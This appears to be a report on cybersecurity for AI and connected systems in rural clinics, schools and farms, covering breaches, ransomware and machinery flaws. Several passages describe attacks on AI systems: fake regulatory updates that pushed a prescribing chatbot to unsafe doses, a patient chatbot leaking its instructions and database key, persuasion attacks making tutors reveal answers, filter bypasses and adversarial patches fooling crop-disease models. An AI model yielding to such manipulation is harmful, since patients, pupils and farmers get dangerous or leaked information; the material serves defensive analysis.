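The clinic should passively monitor the ultrasound machine's network traffic, since active scans can crash fragile equipment. Old devices look unusual beside ordinary computers, but Preuveneers notes that they are predictable because they communicate with the same few machines in the same way. The monitoring program can learn what is normal for each device and raise an alert when the ultrasound machine contacts anything new. A person must then decide whether the cause is an attack, a fault or a visiting engineer.

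A rural clinic with five connected devices can list them on paper, but large hospitals struggle to identify everything on their networks. Rob Demain, who heads the security company e2e-assure, told Infosecurity Magazine that much of their equipment can't run monitoring software and that the hospitals can't see large parts of their networks.

The flaw in the ultrasound machine remains, and an intruder who takes over the archive can still reach the machine. Preuveneers gives no figures on how many attacks such controls prevent.

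### Imaging servers on the public internet

Thousands of imaging servers lack even the basic separation that Preuveneers recommends. Yaben and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, scanned the internet in January 2026 and checked again in April and May. Removing decoys and other false signals cut the apparent number by 39 percent, leaving 3,979 DICOM services that accepted connections without a login or encryption. About 45 percent ran outdated software, and 39 percent had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. Roughly half showed no sign of maintenance over five months. The researchers warned the affected organisations, but this led to only modest, short-lived improvement.

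Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, reached a similar total by another method. They work for TrendAI, which sells network protection. Using the search engine Shodan in November and December 2025, they found 3,627 such servers, including 445 in India, 266 in Brazil and 57 in South Africa. Of the 3,627 servers, 321 ran a 2009 version of the viewing program OsiriX, and 44 percent fell into groups with identical software, another monoculture.

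Huq and Alves stress that nearly all the servers accepted a default name instead of checking which device was connecting. Yaben and colleagues consider name checks weak anyway, because the names travel unencrypted and anyone can copy them. A firewall or an encrypted tunnel would protect the servers much better.

Neither team opened patient files, so the number of patients at risk is unknown. Huq and Alves could identify 334 organisations, and HIPAA Journal reports that 231 of them were health-care bodies such as hospitals, laboratories and imaging centres. It is also unclear how often criminals use these openings. Yaben and colleagues ran a decoy imaging server for 324 days, and most visitors only tested whether it answered. The researchers think skilled attackers recognised the decoy and left, but some visitors may have just been curious.

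Criminals have stolen data from imaging providers. Vital Imaging, a Miami company, told patients in April 2026 about a theft it had noticed 14 months earlier (*Notice of Data Breach*, 2026). A 2025 intrusion at Radiology Associates of Richmond put the data of nearly 266,000 people at risk, according to Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), a weak source because the law firm was looking for clients. Neither document explains how the intruders got in, so these cases don't show that open DICOM servers were to blame.

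Clinics that send scans to an outside AI service may create an opening for attackers. *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports that the American College of Radiology and an imaging-informatics society have issued new cybersecurity guidelines for imaging departments.

### The account from Tanzania

Tanzania's Digital Health Strategy for 2025 to 2030 aims to bring AI diagnostic tools to public hospitals. Aggarwal's *Hospitals at risk as Tanzania adopts AI without proper cyber safeguards* (March 2026) reports warnings from IT auditors and security experts that most facilities lack basic protection. According to these accounts, staff at several public hospitals share logins, many facilities have no encryption and no backup plan, and some have not updated their software for years. The experts want a national minimum standard in place before hospitals adopt AI. It would include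 a second login step, encryption, secure backups and yearly tests.

The article doesn't name an audit report or give a number of hospitals, and Aggarwal is also the main expert it quotes. The claims are plausible, since shared computers are common in much richer hospitals, but they don't show how widespread the problems are in Tanzania.

Most data from elsewhere are counts of incidents, which don't show how many clinics have weaknesses such as shared passwords or a lack of backups. Yaben and colleagues cite a European Commission figure of 309 cybersecurity incidents in the health sector in 2023. Infosecurity Magazine cites a survey by the security company Proofpoint in which 93 percent of health organisations had suffered at least one attack in 2025. The National reports 264,000 security alerts at UK health-care providers in the first five months of 2026, ten times the total for 2025. However,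 an alert isn't a successful attack, and SonicWall, which counted the alerts, sells security products.

### Attacks on the AI tools themselves

Few attacks on clinical AI itself are on record. Public reports from 2025 and 2026 seem to contain no confirmed case in which a criminal harmed a patient by manipulating a model. Such attacks would be easy to miss because the wrong answers they cause would look like ordinary mistakes. Most of the evidence on these attacks comes from research, including the simulated consultations in *JAMA Network Open*.

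Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the security company Mindgard fed fake regulatory updates to Doctronic's public chatbot in January 2026. Doctronic also has a system that renews some prescriptions in Utah. After the fake updates, the chatbot gave an OxyContin dose three times the usual level and called methamphetamine an unrestricted treatment. Mindgard said the flaws remained after it had warned Doctronic.

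Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, replied that text in a chat can't authorise a prescription. Rules outside the model exclude controlled drugs, and MedCity News (2026) adds that the Utah programme doesn't let the system issue new prescriptions or change a treatment plan. If these rules work as described, they act as a mediator. Mindgard didn't test the Utah system, so this remains the company's account. Like any mediator, the rules also wouldn't stop a false medical summary.

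The software around an AI model can be easier to exploit than the model itself. *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend* (Madrid-García and Rujas, 2026) examined a public, retrieval-based chatbot for patients. The chatbot mostly refused to reveal its instructions when asked, but the web page sent them to every visitor's browser, together with an access key for the document database. Despite a published assurance that the system didn't store chats, anyone could read the latest 1,000 conversations without logging in. The conversations contained no names but included patients' full medical questions.

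The developers took the chatbot offline after the researchers warned them in April 2026. The researchers did not check server logs, so their study can't show whether anyone else had read the conversations. They used a commercial AI model for much of the searching. It refused none of their requests, even though they falsely claimed to have built the chatbot.

Criminals have stolen data from two suppliers of AI tools in attacks that did not depend on a weakness in a model. In January 2026, an attacker used phishing to obtain files from Xsolis, whose AI software helps hospitals and insurers review patient care. TechTarget's *Healthcare AI platform Xsolis suffers data breach impacting 1.4M individuals* lists Mayo Clinic among the affected clients, and Ticong (2026), in *Healthcare Vendor Xsolis Reports Breach Affecting 1.4M People*, gives the official count of 1,396,519 people. The attackers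 who broke into Lena Health, whose AI assistant telephones patients, claimed to have complete records of 2,134 people, according to *AI "digital helper" Lena Health breach*. They exploited a flaw that the company had not yet patched, a week or two after the patch came out.

Staff also expose data without any attacker. On 21 September 2026, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore discovered that an employee had uploaded a patient spreadsheet to a public AI tool. CBS News' *Johns Hopkins Bayview warns patients of data breach* reports that the hospital had not approved the tool. WMAR's *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,000+ patients after data sent to AI tool* gives the number of patients as about 3,182. Loma Linda University Health in California had a similar accident in May during a research study, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Loma Linda University Health reports AI platform data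 exposure*.

In an earlier Ontario case, a doctor's AI note-taker joined an online meeting and recorded the details of seven patients, more than a year after the doctor had left the hospital. Mondaq's *AI Scribes And Privacy Risks* explains that the invitation was still in the doctor's personal calendar. The hospital noticed only when the program emailed a transcript to everyone present.

### Ordinary attacks that stop AI too

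Ordinary ransomware has done far more documented damage to care. On 19 February 2026, attackers hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center, which closed all 35 of its clinics. Doctors worked with pen and paper (Lyngaas, 2026, *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi*). The centre cancelled planned operations and chemotherapy appointments but kept its emergency departments open (KIOS, 2026, *Mississippi health system shuts down clinics statewide after ransomware attack*).

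Neither account mentions AI. But officials took every system offline until they could check it, so a healthy AI node on that network would probably have gone offline too. Even a node that kept running would have had no patient records to read. A local model would be much help to a clinic during such an outage only if it could answer guideline questions without a connection to the rest of the hospital. An outage can do more harm in rural areas, where the next hospital may be over 100 miles away, according to John Riggi of the American Hospital Association.

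Other hospitals had similar trouble later in the year. In September, an outage at a Missouri hospital disrupted records, image transfers and the routing of emergency patients. A ransomware group claimed responsibility, but the hospital had not confirmed the claim (DysruptionHub, *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital*, 2026). In November, the University Hospital of Guadeloupe postponed operations and suspended some cancer treatments after a suspected ransomware attack. Investigators were checking whether the hackers had entered through an IT supplier (Antoniuk, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*, 2026).

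Record suppliers hold the data of many hospitals, so a single break-in can affect millions of people. Aesto Health, which helps clinics move records between systems, lost data on more than 9.5 million patients in December 2025 (TechRadar, *More than 9.5 million patients affected by Aesto Health breach*, 2026). A March 2026 attack on CareCloud affected 3,756,469 people and partly disabled one of its six record systems for about eight hours (TechRadar, *Healthtech firm CareCloud reveals March 2026 data breach impacted 3.7 million patients*). A breach at a billing company that serves radiology practices affected 1.2 million patients (Becker's Hospital Review, *RCM vendor data breach affects 1.2 million patients*).

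The break-in most relevant to AI tools happened at a supplier of the health-records company Veradigm. The Record reports that the intruder stole the supplier's login for an interface to patient data and used it to download personal details, but no clinical data. An AI assistant that reads patient records needs the same kind of login. A clinic's assistant does not need to open ten thousand patients' records in an hour, so the record system should limit how many each such login can open in that time.

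More than 65 cyberattacks disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026, according to US Health Management Academy figures reported in The National. The same article describes a Microsoft failure in November, not caused by an attack, that stopped many British hospitals and surgeries from confirming appointments or opening patient information.

### A minimum set for a rural clinic

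The documented cases mostly involve stolen logins, missed updates, ransomware and careless uploads, so a clinic with no IT staff should deal with these first. In this example, one of the invented district's clinics has four staff members and a technician can visit for half a day. The times below are estimates.

| Control | Who sets it up | Continuing cost |
|---|---|---|
| A personal PIN for each person, on screens that lock themselves | Technician | 30 unlocks of 10 seconds, or 5 minutes a day each |
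| Daily backup to one of two encrypted disks, which staff then unplug and lock away | Technician | 5 minutes a day, and a test by a technician twice a year |
| Paper forms and a printed treatment guideline, with a practice hour every three months | Senior nurse | 16 staff hours a year |
| An assistant that reads only the open record and asks before changing medicines | Technician | 10 approvals of 20 seconds, or about 3 minutes a day |
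| Separate networks for visitors and for old devices | Technician | New equipment won't work until a technician has approved it |
| A second login step for anyone who connects from outside | Technician | A few seconds for the technician, nothing for the nurses |
| Updates that the district sends at night | District office | Power overnight, and occasional problems in the morning |
| No patient details in public AI tools | Senior nurse | Staff lose tools they may like |

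The daily tasks take about 28 minutes in total for the whole clinic. The backup and the paper forms should come first, because they keep care going whichever system fails. Staff unplug the backup disk because ransomware can encrypt any disk it can reach. If the server is lost, the clinic loses at most a day's entries, and retyping 40 visits from paper at three minutes each would take two hours.

The PIN is the control most likely to fail in practice. If the screen locks too quickly, the nurses will agree on one PIN, and the clinic will be back to a shared password. A longer delay before locking is better than a shared PIN, at least in a room that patients can't enter alone.

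Along with banning public AI tools, the district should offer an approved tool that does the same job, because a nurse who pastes a patient list into a chatbot usually wants to finish a report quickly. Clinics that can't keep up these controls should stay out of shared training.

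## AI in schools

In a school with an AI tutor, children write much of the record themselves, in conversations that the tutor's software may store in full. In a clinic, by contrast, most records are notes that staff write about patients.

### Where a tutor runs and what it keeps

An AI tutor can run on each pupil's device, on a server that the school or district owns, or in a provider's cloud, where pupils sign in with their school accounts.

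| Arrangement | Where conversations end up | Who else can read them |
|---|---|---|
| On the pupil's device | The tablet, and any online backup | Whoever borrows or finds the tablet |
| Server in the school | The server | Staff with an administrator login |
| One server for the district | The district office | Technicians and the staff they authorise |
| Cloud tutor linked to school accounts | The provider's data centre | Teachers, and the provider's staff and support contractors |

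An app on the device that reports progress to a teacher sends at least part of the conversation elsewhere.

A cloud tutor also receives names, email addresses and class lists from the school's account system. Schools like this arrangement because one account for the tutor, the homework platform and email leaves children with fewer passwords to forget. A pupil who gives a friend that password to share a homework file also lets the friend read the pupil's tutor conversations.

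Hosted platforms can keep conversations for a long time. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, studied 214 chatbots that educators had built on Playlab, a non-profit platform that stores a transcript of every conversation. The transcripts gave them more than 17,000 messages to analyse, written over a year and a half. All the users were adults in higher education, but a school using such a platform would build up the same kind of archive.

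### What children tell a chatbot

A pupil who asks an AI tutor for help with an essay about home may mention a parent's illness, a divorce or an uncle without residence papers. The school never asked for this information, and the teacher who set up the tutor may not know that the server stores it. A blackmailer, a violent parent whom the family has left or an immigration officer might want to read it.

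The best figures on such disclosures come from Securly, a company that filters internet use for schools. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports Securly's analysis of nearly 1.2 million exchanges between pupils and AI tools over less than three months. About one in 50, more than 24,000, suggested a risk of violence, bullying or self-harm. One pupil asked for help with an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. At that rate, a school whose 400 pupils each had 100 exchanges a year would store about 800 of this kind. Securly sells the service that flagged the exchanges. Pupils also used ChatGPT more often than tools made for schools, so the rate for an AI tutor may differ.

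No leak of a school tutor's logs seems to have become public, but closely similar incidents have been reported. In January 2026, security researchers found that anyone with a Gmail account could open more than 50,000 conversations between children and AI soft toys made by Bondu. According to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*, the logs also included names, birth dates and family details. Bondu closed the page quickly and said it had found no misuse. Two months later, a hacker claimed to have broken into a tip line for reporting school safety concerns to show that the tips were neither secure nor anonymous. According to Langreo and Prothero's *A Potential Breach of an Anonymous Tip App* (2026), more than 30,000 schools may be affected.

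### Pupils who test the limits

Of the requests that Securly's customers blocked for breaking their rules, 95 percent came from pupils who wanted the AI to do their schoolwork. iAfrica's *ChatGPT For Teens Rated With ‘Unacceptable Risk’ For Teens* reports that testers from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, found it easy to get around the study mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI disputes parts of the testers' method.

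In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) gave each AI tutor the answer to a maths problem and told it not to reveal the answer, while a second model played a pupil trying to get it. Most of the tutors were open-weight models, several of them small enough to run on a school server. The most effective approach was to invent a reason why the tutor ought to give the answer, which succeeded in 74 percent of conversations on average, after about five turns. Leaks became less common when the tutor planned each reply first or another model checked its replies, though both methods would slow down a server shared by a whole class.

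A leaked answer spoils one exercise, but a pupil could probably use similar persuasion to extract a classmate's marks if the software supplied them to the AI tutor. The tutor would hold the marks as text in its input, just as it held the answer.

A filter can stop some attacks, but a strict one disrupts lessons. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026), one system let 46 percent of attacks through and blocked no harmless messages. NeMo Guardrails stopped every attack on its stricter setting but also blocked 16 percent of harmless messages. If 30 pupils each sent ten harmless messages in a lesson, it would block nearly 50 of them. Its more permissive setting let through only 2.4 percent of attacks and blocked no harmless messages, so it looks like the better choice for a school. But the test messages were synthetic, and real pupils tell each other which wording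 gets past a filter.

Teachers who set up chatbots rarely prepare for misuse. In Xiao and colleagues' study, the builders had not tested for 74 percent of the misuse that users later attempted. Only 1.6 percent of the instructions they wrote mentioned confidentiality.

### Devices at home and teachers as administrators

When students take school tablets home, they may connect them to the family's Wi-Fi and share them with younger siblings. The tablets could be stolen, or come back with games, saved passwords and software that nobody at school has checked.

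At many small schools, the administrator is a teacher who looks after the server between lessons. If she types the administrator password on the classroom computer in front of 30 pupils, one of them may remember it. She may also use that password for the marks system, because she already has a dozen others to remember.

Pupils' data also stay sensitive for an unusually long time. A note about a nine-year-old's behaviour or learning difficulties could embarrass that person at 40, and unlike a password, it cannot be replaced.

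### The PowerSchool breach

PowerSchool sells software that schools use for enrolment, attendance, and medical and emergency information. On 7 January 2025, it told its customers that an attacker had copied data from their systems. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025), the attacker used a technical support subcontractor's login to enter the company's support portal, which didn't require a second login step. From there, the attacker could enter the pupil database of any school authority that had left remote maintenance switched on, and used a script to copy the tables of pupils and staff.

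PowerSchool discovered the theft on 28 December 2024, when the ransom demand arrived. Someone had also used the login from the theft in August and September, but the logs didn't go back far enough to show whether they had taken data then. Some contracts required PowerSchool to report a breach within 24 hours, but it took ten days to tell its customers.

The breach affected about 5.2 million people in Canada, 3.86 million of them in Ontario. The worldwide total is less certain. *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) gives figures of more than 60 million pupils and 10 million teachers, taken from the extortion threat. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit allege that the breach affected nearly 50 million people. *Unmasking EdTech's Surveillance Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Nhando, 2026) lists medical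 conditions, disability support, disciplinary records and family income among the stolen data.

PowerSchool paid the ransom and watched a video that appeared to show the thieves deleting the files. In May 2025, several school boards received new ransom demands over the same data. That October, a US court sentenced Matthew Lane, a 20-year-old former student, to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution.

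Canada's federal privacy commissioner ended his investigation into PowerSchool in return for security commitments (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2025). The Ontario and Alberta commissioners were harder on the schools, finding that some or all of the school bodies in their provinces had failed to check the company's safeguards or to limit its remote access (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach*, 2025). They also asked their governments to help schools bargain with suppliers, since a small school board has little influence over a company of that size. In the United States, courts had combined 55 lawsuits by April 2025, and on 26 October 2026 a judge allowed a medical-privacy claim to continue (National Law Review, *Could School Software Be a Health-Care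 Provider?*, 2026).

Schools made the theft worse by keeping data they no longer needed. One Ontario board's pupil records went back to 1965. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the attacker took 244,917 health-card numbers. The province's privacy commissioner concluded in *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026) that the education department had no authority to collect the numbers.

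### Incidents at suppliers in 2026

Attackers broke into several other education suppliers in 2026. No AI tutor was reported as the cause of these breaches, but a cloud tutor would rely on the same kinds of accounts and suppliers.

Instructure, which owns the learning platform Canvas, discovered a breach on 29 April. *A Cyberattack on Canvas Could Cause Lasting Aftershocks for Schools* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026) reports that the intruder exploited a weakness connected with free teacher accounts. The intruder probably obtained names, student numbers and private messages in at least one district. Instructure took Canvas offline during final exams at many universities. The criminals claimed to have 275 million records from about 9,000 institutions, according to *Latest Canvas Attack Shows Schools Still Struggle With Cybersecurity* (EdSurge, 2026). Instructure then made a deal with them and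 accepted their assurance that they had destroyed the data, much as PowerSchool had done.

Between May and September, intruders, apparently using a stolen login, repeatedly copied pupil files from Educational Testing Service, which works for California's education department. TechRadar's *Millions of California students have sensitive data stolen* gives a figure of 17 million pupils, but it multiplies one year's enrolment by three, which counts most children more than once. In August, hackers entered Frontline Education's systems through a flaw in another company's software. Frontline, whose products include one for school nurses' notes, took about two months to confirm that pupils' data were among those stolen, according to Cybernews' *Hackers breach school tech giant serving 50 million students nationwide* (2026).

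EdSurge also cites a 2025 report by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, in which 82 percent of school organisations reported a security incident and 9,300 incidents were confirmed. An incident may be much less serious than a theft of data, so the share of organisations that had data stolen may be lower.

### 400 records or 40,000

The invented district has 100 schools with 400 pupils each. Suppose that the tutor keeps one record per pupil, containing the pupil's conversations.

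| Arrangement | Pupils' records that one break-in exposes |
|---|---|
| Tutor on each pupil's own tablet | 1 |
| One server per school, each with its own administrator password | 400 |
| One central store for the district | 40,000 |
| One server per school, all with the same administrator password | Up to 40,000 |

If 100 servers have separate passwords, a thief would need to break into all of them to collect as much data as one central store holds. Whether 100 lightly guarded servers are safer overall than one well-guarded store also depends on how often break-ins succeed.

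If every school's server has the same administrator password, storing records separately no longer limits a breach to one school. Suppose a pupil reads the password off a note in one school and sells it to someone who can reach the district's network. If the schools connect as often as the rest of the fleet, 60 of the 100 servers are online daily, so the buyer can copy 24,000 records on the first day. The total rises to 34,000 within a week, when 85 schools have connected, and to all 40,000 within a month.

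In the PowerSchool breach, who could log in mattered more than where the server was. Of the 21 Ontario institutions, 19 kept their pupil database in PowerSchool's cloud and two kept it on their own premises, but the same support login worked for both. PowerSchool told the commissioner that institutions that hadn't set remote maintenance to "always on" escaped the attack, though the commissioner found that the attacker could also enter where a school had allowed access during that period.

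The district can avoid this with a separate password for each server and the same time-limited connections that protect old medical equipment. If a thief took over a technician's account while connections to two schools were open, the thief could reach 800 records. But the list of 100 passwords also needs strong protection.

### Controls that suit a school

The easiest way to protect conversations is to delete them early. If a school year has 40 weeks and the server deletes conversations after two, a thief who copies the server's data gets about a twentieth of the year's text. Teachers then can't look back over a term, so they may want to save a mark or a short comment. The school also needs to delete old accounts. In a six-year school with 400 pupils, about 67 leave each year. If the school never deleted their records, it would hold data on about 2,300 people in its thirtieth year.

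Records of who logged in and when should be kept longer than the text children write, because investigators need these records and they don't contain that text. The Ontario commissioner cites Canadian guidance to keep security logs for at least six months and critical logs for 13 months.

Early deletion must not prevent adults from learning that a child is in danger. A tutor that keeps everything on the tablet protects privacy best, but no adult will see a message about suicide. The software can instead alert one named member of staff, who reads the message that day and follows the school's usual child-protection procedure. Pupils should know that this can happen. For less urgent matters, CoSN's *Your AI Tutoring Vendor Is Building a Psych Profile of Every Student* argues that "the safest digital record for these categories is no digital record." CoSN, an association of school technology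 leaders, gives the example of a teacher who notices that a pupil seems discouraged after a test and can talk to a counsellor.

Teachers who administer the server should have a separate account for that work, and their lesson account should show only their own classes. Switching between the two takes a few seconds. The administration page should work only from the staff network. Every school also needs a second administrator who can reset passwords when the first is ill.

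An AI tutor needs a year group, a topic and perhaps a setting such as larger print, but no direct link to pupil records. The teacher can enter these details without giving the medical reason for the setting. At one minute per pupil, this takes half an hour for a class of 30. If a pupil persuades the tutor to ignore its rules, or hides a prompt injection in an uploaded essay, the pupil still can't obtain a classmate's record because the tutor has no access to it.

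At the end of the year, staff should collect the devices, erase them and reinstall the approved software. At five minutes each, 100 tablets take a little over eight hours. Some tablets won't come back, because families move away or children lose them. The school should close the accounts on those tablets the same day, even if it expects to get them back in September.

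## AI in farm advice and farm machinery

Farm services use AI to diagnose diseases from photographs, to advise farmers by phone or chat, and to control irrigation, drones and tractors. A wrong instruction to a farm can ruin a crop within days. False input can enter any of these systems, but the number of fields it puts at risk varies greatly from one system to another.

| Use | Path of the data | Where false input enters | Possible harm | Reach |
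|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Leaf, camera, model, farmer | The leaf or the photograph | Wrong treatment, or none | One field |
| Advice | Weather, price and pest data, model, message, farmer | The data, the sender's account or a fake sender | Wrong spraying, planting or selling | Every farmer on the list |
| Control | Sensor or satellite position, controller, valve or motor | The sensor, the command server or an update | Drought, flooding, a crash or a standstill | One field, or every machine of one make |

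### Deceptive photographs of crops

A diagnosis app calculates a score for each disease from the pixels of a photograph and displays the disease with the highest score. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which pixels to change so that a wrong answer scores highest. Luo, Li and Zheng (2021) say their paper, *A Study of Adversarial Attacks and Detection on Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Identification*, is the first study of such attacks on plant-disease models.

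In *AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that recognise diseases of cassava, a staple root crop. They used 21,397 photographs from field surveys in Uganda, most of which farmers had taken in their own gardens. The researchers altered four small squares in a photograph, which together covered about 2 percent of its area.

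| Model | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Correct answers that survived the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.1% | 38.8% |
| Simple-ViT | 75.0% | 7.4% |
| ViT-S | 73.5% | 0.3% |
| DeiT | 71.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepViT | 70.6% | 6.1% |

The last column counts only photographs the model classified correctly before the attack, so ViT-B still got about a third of all photographs right under attack. The paper's abstract gives a result of nearly zero for most models, which fits ViT-S much better than ViT-B or DeiT. Placing the squares at random worked almost as well as choosing their positions carefully.

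The attack changed 90 percent of the correct answers for healthy leaves but only 14 percent for mosaic disease, the most common class in the data. A farmer who is told that healthy plants are diseased may buy and spray pesticide unnecessarily.

Wu and colleagues altered only image files, using the models' internal calculations. A skilled attacker could try to extract a copy of the model from an offline app such as PlantVillage Nuru, which UNDP describes, because the app has to store it on the phone. The attack is harder on a real leaf because wind, shadow and camera angle change the image the model receives. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes a patch designed on a computer to disrupt the detection of vehicles from above. Researchers printed it about 1.2 metres square and fixed it to the roof of a Jeep, where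 it had no apparent effect. That test didn't involve crops, but it is a reason to doubt that the cassava results would hold unchanged in a field.

Bad light can reduce a model's accuracy as much as an attack can. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested a model that identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. The model classified 99.6 percent of the original photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 23.9 percent at the brightest setting and 23.2 percent at the darkest. An adviser who gets a strange diagnosis can't tell from the answer alone whether somebody tampered with the photograph or the light was bad.

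Developers can train a model on altered images to make it more resistant to such alterations, but the evidence that this works is mixed. A lemon-leaf model trained this way in *An Ensemble Deep Learning Approach for Reliable and Scalable Lemon Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) scored 99.6 percent on unaltered images, but 84.7 percent at a moderate level of alteration and 45.1 percent at twice that level. *CottonLeafVision* (2026) reports accuracy above 98 percent at every level. Accuracy even rose slightly as the alterations grew, which is odd for an attack, and the figures may come from unaltered images.

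Few people would profit from deceiving one farmer's app, but the incentive is stronger if a ministry pays compensation based on photographs, or if a district adds up diagnoses to decide where to send pest warnings. Advisers can check a diagnosis by photographing several leaves in the shade, comparing the app's answers and inspecting the plant themselves, which takes a few minutes per visit.

### False data and false advisers

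An advice service combines rainfall data from a weather station or forecasting office, prices from traders and pest reports from farmers. A model turns these into a recommendation in the local language, and a program sends it to a list of phones. An attacker can alter the data from any of these sources without tampering with the model.

A false forecast of rain may lead farmers to skip irrigation or sow into soil that stays dry. False reports of a caterpillar outbreak can cause needless spraying, and one person can send many of them by using several SIM cards. Deleting genuine reports is worse, because the pest then spreads while farmers wait.

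Falsifying price data is the clearest way for an attacker to profit. Suppose a dishonest trader gets the service to quote 30 cents a kilogram for maize when the market price is 40. If 2,000 farmers each sell him 500 kilograms at the false price, they lose $100,000 in total.

The reference documents behind the advice can be poisoned in the same way as a clinic's guidelines. The ministry's own systems may also be poorly secured. In 2026, inspectors at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) found that 73 of its 82 AI uses lacked the required security authorisation, according to MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds* (2026). This is a gap in approval and record-keeping, not evidence that intruders had entered those systems.

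An attacker can also imitate the service without breaking into it. Many mobile networks let a sender choose the name that appears above a text message, so a fake warning can appear in the same thread as the real ones. Phone calls can be faked too. The National Farmers' Union (NFU), which represents farmers in England and Wales, warned in November 2026 that criminals were using AI to mimic people's voices and request money, according to FarmingUK's *NFU warns farmers over ransomware attacks targeting cold stores*. The warning was about scams in general, but an adviser whom 250 farmers know by voice would be an obvious person to imitate, whether to request a "registration fee" or to sell fake seed.

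A service can publish one phone number, print it on a card at each centre and promise never to ask for money by phone. Farmers who doubt a message can then call that number. This costs little, but it fails if nobody answers during planting.

### Irrigation, tractors and drones

An irrigation controller reads the soil moisture, calculates how much water the crop needs and opens a valve. A steering kit compares a tractor's satellite position with a planned line and turns the wheel. A spraying drone follows a map, so someone who moves a boundary on that map can make the drone spray pesticide on a neighbour's vegetables or into a well.

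The best-documented flaws are in the FJD AT2, a kit from the Chinese company FJDynamics that adds automatic steering to an ordinary tractor. Felix Eberstaller and Bernhard Rader of the Austrian company Limes Security presented their findings at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. Dark Reading's *Hackers Make Hay* reports that they gained access to connected tractors across the world, particularly in Asia and Europe. f0rw4rd's *Talks & Presentations*, a security researcher's page about the team's talks, gives the number of affected tractors as more than 46,000.

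The manufacturer, FJDynamics, confirmed the central findings in its *External Penetration Testing Vulnerability Remediation Report* (2025), which lists 11 flaws and credits Limes Security with finding them. The most far-reaching flaw, in the server that passes messages to and from the tractors, let an outsider without any special access read the machines' positions and send commands to all connected devices. The tablet in the cab also installed new software without checking who had signed it, and many installations shared one built-in key.

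The report is less clear about whether an attacker could steer a tractor from far away. FJDynamics mentions manipulating the steering only when discussing an outdated version of Android, which an attacker within Bluetooth range could exploit. It doesn't specify which commands the message server would have passed on, or how many tractors were exposed. Remote tracking and interference are therefore well established, but the claim of full remote control depends on the researchers' account.

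FJDynamics planned to secure the message server worldwide by 23 July 2025, which would protect every tractor at once. The flaws in the cab are slower to fix because a support engineer has to release the update for each machine and someone has to install it. The company recommends a newer version of Android to protect against the Bluetooth flaw, but the published fixes cover only the server, the app and the firmware.

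Other manufacturers have made similar mistakes. In 2021, a researcher known as Sick Codes described how he and his colleagues got into the online centre that John Deere's customers use to manage their equipment. He warned that an intruder could over-spray fields or block planting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Deere later fixed the flaws. A year later, he showed that he could control several Deere tractors through their touchscreens (Popular Science's *John Deere tractors are getting the jailbreak treatment from hackers*). This attack requires someone in the cab.

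In 2026, Andreas Makris gained control of every active garden robot made by Yarbo, because they all had the same administrator password. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that each software update restored this password even if an owner had changed it. The robots have blades and weigh over 200 pounds (90 kilograms). They aren't farm machines, but a shared password on a fleet of farm drones or valves would also let an attacker control the whole fleet.

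A British campaign group, the Coalition on Secure Technology, warned that Chinese-made communication modules in tractors, drones and irrigation systems could let outsiders disable the equipment or alter its data, according to National Herald's *Chinese components in connected farm equipment pose risk to UK food security*. The group gave no recorded case of sabotage on a farm.

Attacks on refrigeration have shown that criminals will interfere with physical equipment. In the French supermarket case, they used remote access built into refrigeration systems that no longer received security updates (Legal 500's *Cold Storage, Hot Targets*, 2026). On 5 November 2026, CISA and four other US agencies warned that such attacks could also leave operators unaware that food was too warm (MeriTalk's *GAO Urges USDA and FDA to Step Up Food Sector Cyber Preparedness*, 2026). Operators could still detect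 the problem by reading a separate thermometer with no network connection.

Eight days later, the NFU reported attempted ransomware attacks on farm cold stores, where growers keep potatoes and vegetables. According to FarmingUK, the union didn't confirm how many farms were involved, whether they were in the UK or whether any attempt succeeded.

### Why timing matters

A three-day service failure may do no lasting harm in a quiet month, but at harvest it can cause a farmer to lose part of the crop.

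Suppose a cooperative has ten harvesters that each cut 10 hectares a day, and 1,000 hectares of ripe grain to cut in the 12 dry days before the rains. The harvest takes ten days, so the cooperative can still finish if an attack stops the machines for two days. If the machines stop for five days, 300 hectares will still be uncut when the rains begin.

Irrigation has a similar margin. If the soil holds 30 millimetres of water that the crop can easily use, and the crop takes up 6 millimetres a day in hot weather, the field can go five days without irrigation. In cool weather, when the crop takes up 2 millimetres a day, the field can go 15 days.

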